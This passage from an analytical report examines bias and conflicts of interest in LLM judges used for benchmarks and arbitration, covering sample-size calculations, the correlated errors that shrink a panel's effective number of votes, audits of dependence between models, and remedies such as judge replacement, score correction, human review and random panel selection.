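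The operator should set the limit before anyone sees the data, or each side will argue for the limit that suits it. A sensible limit is the smallest lead that the operator would report as a win. Similarly, MLPerf's committee may waive the correction of an error in an entry if the error changes performance by less than 2% and doesn't affect the order of the competitors.

Awuni and colleagues found an average family lift of 6.7 percentage points. To detect a lift of that size, a test has to distinguish a win rate of 56.7% from one of 50%. The number of independent judgments needed from each judge is

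$$n = \frac{(1.96 + 0.84)^2\,[p_1(1-p_1) + p_2(1-p_2)]}{(p_1 - p_2)^2}$$

The 1.96 limits false alarms to 5%, and the 0.84 gives an 80% chance of detecting a real difference. With $p_1 = 0.567$ and $p_2 = 0.5$, $n$ is about 865. That is far more than the 114 comparisons mentioned earlier, which were enough to detect a much larger bias against a known baseline of 50%. Detecting a difference between 52% and 50% would take about 9,800 judgments from each judge.

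The operator needs more judgments when several come from the same prompt, because they tend to go the same way. With ten judgments per prompt and a correlation of 0.1 between them, the operator has to multiply the original number by 1 + 9 × 0.1 = 1.9, which gives about 1,640 judgments per judge. Awuni and colleagues had 48 judgments per prompt and treated the prompt as the unit when calculating their confidence intervals.

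A paired test can reduce the number of answer pairs needed. Yang and colleagues used McNemar's test in their study of judge replacement. It counts only the items on which two judges disagree. If the related and unrelated judges disagree on 30% of the answer pairs, about 520 pairs are enough to detect the same 6.7-point difference.

Adding more judges doesn't solve the problem, because a challenger who counts each vote as separate evidence could claim a bias that the data don't support. In *Agreement Overstates Evidence*, Hossain, Yousefi and Lim (2026) had ten judges compare better and worse answers, and drew thousands of samples of 100 answer pairs. On one type of task, a test that treated the 1,000 votes in each sample as separate observations found a significant difference in 79% of samples, compared with 52% when the test counted each answer pair once.

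### Where the data would come from

A legal dispute produces one decision, and running a model on the same case repeatedly adds little information about its general accuracy. Yang and colleagues sampled the same models repeatedly and found that their errors were correlated at 0.66 to 0.97. Even at 0.66, 865 runs of one case provide only about as much information about a model's general accuracy as 1.5 independent judgments.

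Rerunning a case can show whether a party's name affected the result. The operator would run the case several hundred times each with the real name and an invented one. If the model's developer wins 70% of the runs under its own name and 50% under the invented one, the name is affecting the result, whichever side should win. This test doesn't work if the facts identify the company anyway, and it can't detect a preference for a familiar writing style.

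For most other biases, the evidence must exist before the dispute begins. An arbitral institution could run a standing test on every model it offers, using past or invented cases, and publish the results. *Screening LLM Judges Without Ground Truth* (2026), an evaluation of a dental hygiene coach, shows how to choose the judges for such a test. Some of its judges came from the same family as the model being evaluated, one came from the family that supplied the training data, and a Gemma model with neither tie was the control. Each judge scored 200 responses in each of six conditions. An institution would need a larger test, because with yes-or-no verdicts, 200 responses per condition would reliably reveal only differences of about 14 percentage points or more.

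When a developer has refused to disclose a tie, the reviewer should require less proof from the other side. For example, the reviewer could test only for bias in the suspected direction and accept a 20% chance of failing an unbiased judge. This would reduce the number of judgments needed from 865 to about 310. The error rate is high, but the developer could avoid the test by answering the question about ties.

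### Replacing, correcting or reviewing

Replacement is usually the best remedy, because it removes the conflict of interest and takes little effort. An operator can also replace a judge voluntarily, as an arbitrator can withdraw without admitting bias. The operator should do this before seeing the results. Otherwise, it could keep changing judges until its favourite wins.

On a panel, the operator can drop the related judge's vote, but it should add a replacement judge so that the majority rule stays the same. Dropping votes can also correct errors unrelated to any conflict. Hossain and colleagues examined 319 answer pairs on which a panel's majority was wrong, and found that removing one cluster of judges with correlated errors made the majority right on 104 of them. That figure covers only verdicts that were initially wrong, and removing judges can also make correct verdicts wrong.

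Score correction keeps the judge and adjusts its verdicts. The calibration method that worked best against preference leakage needs examples for estimating the bias. Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *UDA*, developed a method that needs no human labels. It starts with Elo ratings, a system from chess. After each comparison, a candidate's rating changes by

$$K\,(r - p)$$

where $r$ is 1 for a win and 0 for a loss, $p$ is the expected chance of winning, and $K$ is normally fixed at 32. A win over an equally rated opponent adds 32 × (1 − 0.5) = 16 points. UDA uses a small neural network to choose $K$ for each comparison and soften the result, based partly on how closely each answer resembles the judge's own answer to the prompt. For a win that looks like self-preference, it might set $K$ to 10 and $r$ to 0.7, so the win adds only 2 points.

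The network learns by pulling each judge's ratings towards the judges' average. Zhang and colleagues tested it with ten models that served as both judges and candidates. On 100 new prompts, the spread between the judges' ratings fell by 63.4%, and their average correlation with human judgments rose from 0.651 to 0.812.

However, the plain average of the judges' uncorrected ratings had a correlation of 0.89. An operator that already has verdicts from ten judges would do better to average them. UDA makes more sense for an operator that can run only one judge and has a network trained by someone else.

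Zhang and colleagues acknowledge that the method can also make good judges less accurate, because it pulls them towards the average. If most judges share a bias, the method could make a fair judge more biased. When the researchers removed the information about the judge's own answers, the judges agreed even more closely, but their correlation with human judgments dropped to 0.510, below the uncorrected figure. A correction that makes judges agree therefore still has to pass a check against human judgments.

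Human review is the natural remedy in legal disputes. If a party successfully challenges a model that drafts awards, such as the American Arbitration Association's, the human arbitrator should decide without the draft, because correcting a biased draft is harder than starting afresh. For large rankings, people can check only a sample. *JuryProbe* (2026) offers a way to choose it by testing when a panel's agreement on factual claims is unreliable and sending the riskiest approvals to be checked against evidence.

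### How many votes a panel is worth

A panel seems to offer a simpler solution, because one biased judge can't decide the result alone. How much the other judges add depends on whether they make the same mistakes. If $n$ judges have an average error correlation of $r$, they provide about as much information as

$$n_{\text{eff}} = \frac{n}{1 + (n-1)r}$$

independent judges. As $n$ grows, the result approaches a ceiling of $1/r$.

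| Number of judges | r = 0 | r = 0.20 | r = 0.39 | r = 0.56 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 3.0 | 2.1 | 1.7 | 1.4 |
| 9 | 9.0 | 3.5 | 2.2 | 1.6 |
| 100 | 100.0 | 4.8 | 2.5 | 1.8 |

In *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, Kohli (2026) measured the correlation for nine models from seven families. The models decided whether one sentence followed from another, contradicted it or did neither. The correct answer for each of the 1,000 items was the majority view of 100 human annotators. The average correlation was 0.391, so the nine judges were equivalent to 2.18 independent ones.

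The panel was right on 72.0% of items, almost the same as its best member's 71.8%. If the judges had made their errors independently, the panel would have been right on about 94%. The judges agreed unanimously on 319 items and were wrong on 9.1% of those, whereas independent judges would have been wrong on about 0.02% of their unanimous verdicts. On a second set of sentences, the best judge was right 84.2% of the time and the panel 77.7%, but an operator can identify the best judge only if it already has correct answers for some items.

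Many of the items were ambiguous, which could make judges look more alike than they would on clearer questions. On the 179 items where at least 80% of the annotators agreed, the panel was still worth only 2.67 independent judges. Better methods of weighting the votes closed at most 11% of the gap between the panel's accuracy and what independent judges would achieve.

Choosing judges from different model families didn't help either. When Kohli kept only the best judge from each family, the seven that remained were equivalent to 1.93 independent votes. The two most similar judges, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, came from different companies. A panel of seven could therefore pass every check on the conflict lists and still provide only about two independent votes.

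Newer models may be even more alike. Hossain and colleagues found a correlation of 0.56 among GPT-5.6 Sol, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5, which makes the three equivalent to 1.41 independent judges. A panel of six leading models and five small open ones was equivalent to 3.83. The larger panel's majority was less accurate than that of the three models on general test pairs (91.5% against 93.3%) but more accurate on safety questions (71.3% against 68.0%). An operator needs to know both how accurate its judges are and how often they fail together.

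A low correlation between judges is not enough to clear a panel, and the effective number of judges can also be misleading. In one test, Hossain and colleagues reversed some of the correct labels on pairs where judges with a strong position bias had chosen the worse answer. The measured correlation fell and the effective number of judges rose from 3.4 to 6.0, even though the majority was now wrong more often.

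### Auditing dependence between models

An audit can reveal similar behaviour even when developers keep their training data secret. Kuai, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *A Statistical Framework for Auditing Behavioral Dependence and Induced Bias*, looked at which questions 18 models from six families got wrong. One of their measures gives more weight to shared failures on easy questions:

$$\mathrm{BEI}(i,j) = \frac{1}{T}\sum_{t=1}^{T} a_t\,(Y_{i,t}Y_{j,t} - p_{i,t}p_{j,t})$$

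$T$ is the number of questions and $a_t$ is how easy question $t$ is, from 0 to 1. $Y$ is 1 if a model fails the question, and $p$ is its expected chance of failing. Suppose two models each have a 10% chance of failing a question with an easiness of 0.9. If both fail, the question adds 0.9 × (1 − 0.01) = 0.89 to the sum. If they each have an 80% chance of failing a question with an easiness of 0.2, both failing adds only 0.2 × (1 − 0.64) = 0.07. A second measure is how often the models choose the same wrong answer, adjusting for wrong answers that most models tend to choose.

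The researchers calculated both measures from questions on biology and psychology, then had three of the models judge answers on law and business. When a judge and a candidate shared more failures, the judge's approval of that candidate's answers tended to be less reliable. The correlations were 0.508 and 0.520, and only slightly lower on mathematics problems. Weak candidates may explain part of this pattern, because they have more failures to share and give a judge more wrong answers to approve.

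Kuai and colleagues also used the measures to give dependent judges less weight. Accuracy rose from 84.7% with a simple majority to 88.2%, but weighting judges by accuracy alone gave 88.1%. The audit therefore seems more useful for choosing judges, or for supporting a challenge, than for adjusting votes. Kuai and colleagues warn that their results are a snapshot, so an institution would have to repeat the audit for new model versions.

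### Whether large panels make challenges unnecessary

The Kleros article for Wolters Kluwer raised the possibility that large panels could replace challenges, but this fails when the judges share a leaning. If every judge leans three points towards the company, the panel's average does too, however many judges there are.

A majority vote can amplify a shared leaning. Suppose 101 judges decide evenly balanced cases, and each finds for the company 55% of the time. Even if their votes are independent, the majority will find for the company in about 84% of cases, so a single judge with the same leaning would be fairer.

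Panels are much better at limiting one conflicted judge's influence. If one of nine judges favours its relative by 6.7 points and the other eight are neutral, the average moves by only 0.7 points. AURA-Eval's reassuring result for its panel of three fits this pattern. A large panel can therefore make it less urgent to challenge one member, but parties still need to be able to challenge the whole panel, including the pool of models it came from.

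### Tactical challenges, cost and stacked panels

Parties sometimes challenge arbitrators to cause delay, and few of those challenges succeed. Delay is a weaker motive with judge models, because regrading is fast, but a losing developer may still hope for a more lenient judge. Repeated testing would help such a developer find grounds for a challenge. If ten developers each test an unbiased judge for bias at the 5% significance level, and the tests are independent, there is about a 40% chance that at least one finds a "significant" bias.

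The operator can run one test for everybody, with a correction for the number of comparisons, and draw any replacement judge at random from a list it published in advance, so that a challenger can't choose its next judge. MLPerf asks companies to discuss an objection with each other before the committee decides, and under its rules review is not meant "to litigate details in an effort to disqualify competitors".

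The cost is modest for a ranking. At the *K-Bench* price of 21 cents per assessment, 865 judgments from each of two judges would cost about $360, which a losing challenger could reasonably pay. That is too much for a consumer with a $60 claim, so in consumer cases the institution or the company that chose the model should pay for the standing test.

The most awkward objection to disclosure is that it could help people rig panels. Awuni and colleagues warn that someone who knows which model families the judges belong to could use that information to build a panel that favours one family. An operator that knows which judges lean towards its own model could choose three of them, none with a red-list tie, and publish an impressive disclosure form. Secrecy wouldn't prevent this, because the operator could still run the tests privately, and nobody else would know about the leanings.

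A better safeguard is to limit the operator's choice of judges. The operator should publish the pool of eligible judges, lock the candidates' answers, and only then draw the panel by lot. Awuni and colleagues also recommend that no candidate's model family dominate the panel, and that the operator report how the results change with a balanced panel. If the balanced panel picks a different winner, the operator should report a tie. In a legal dispute, where somebody has to win, the case should go to a human arbitrator instead.
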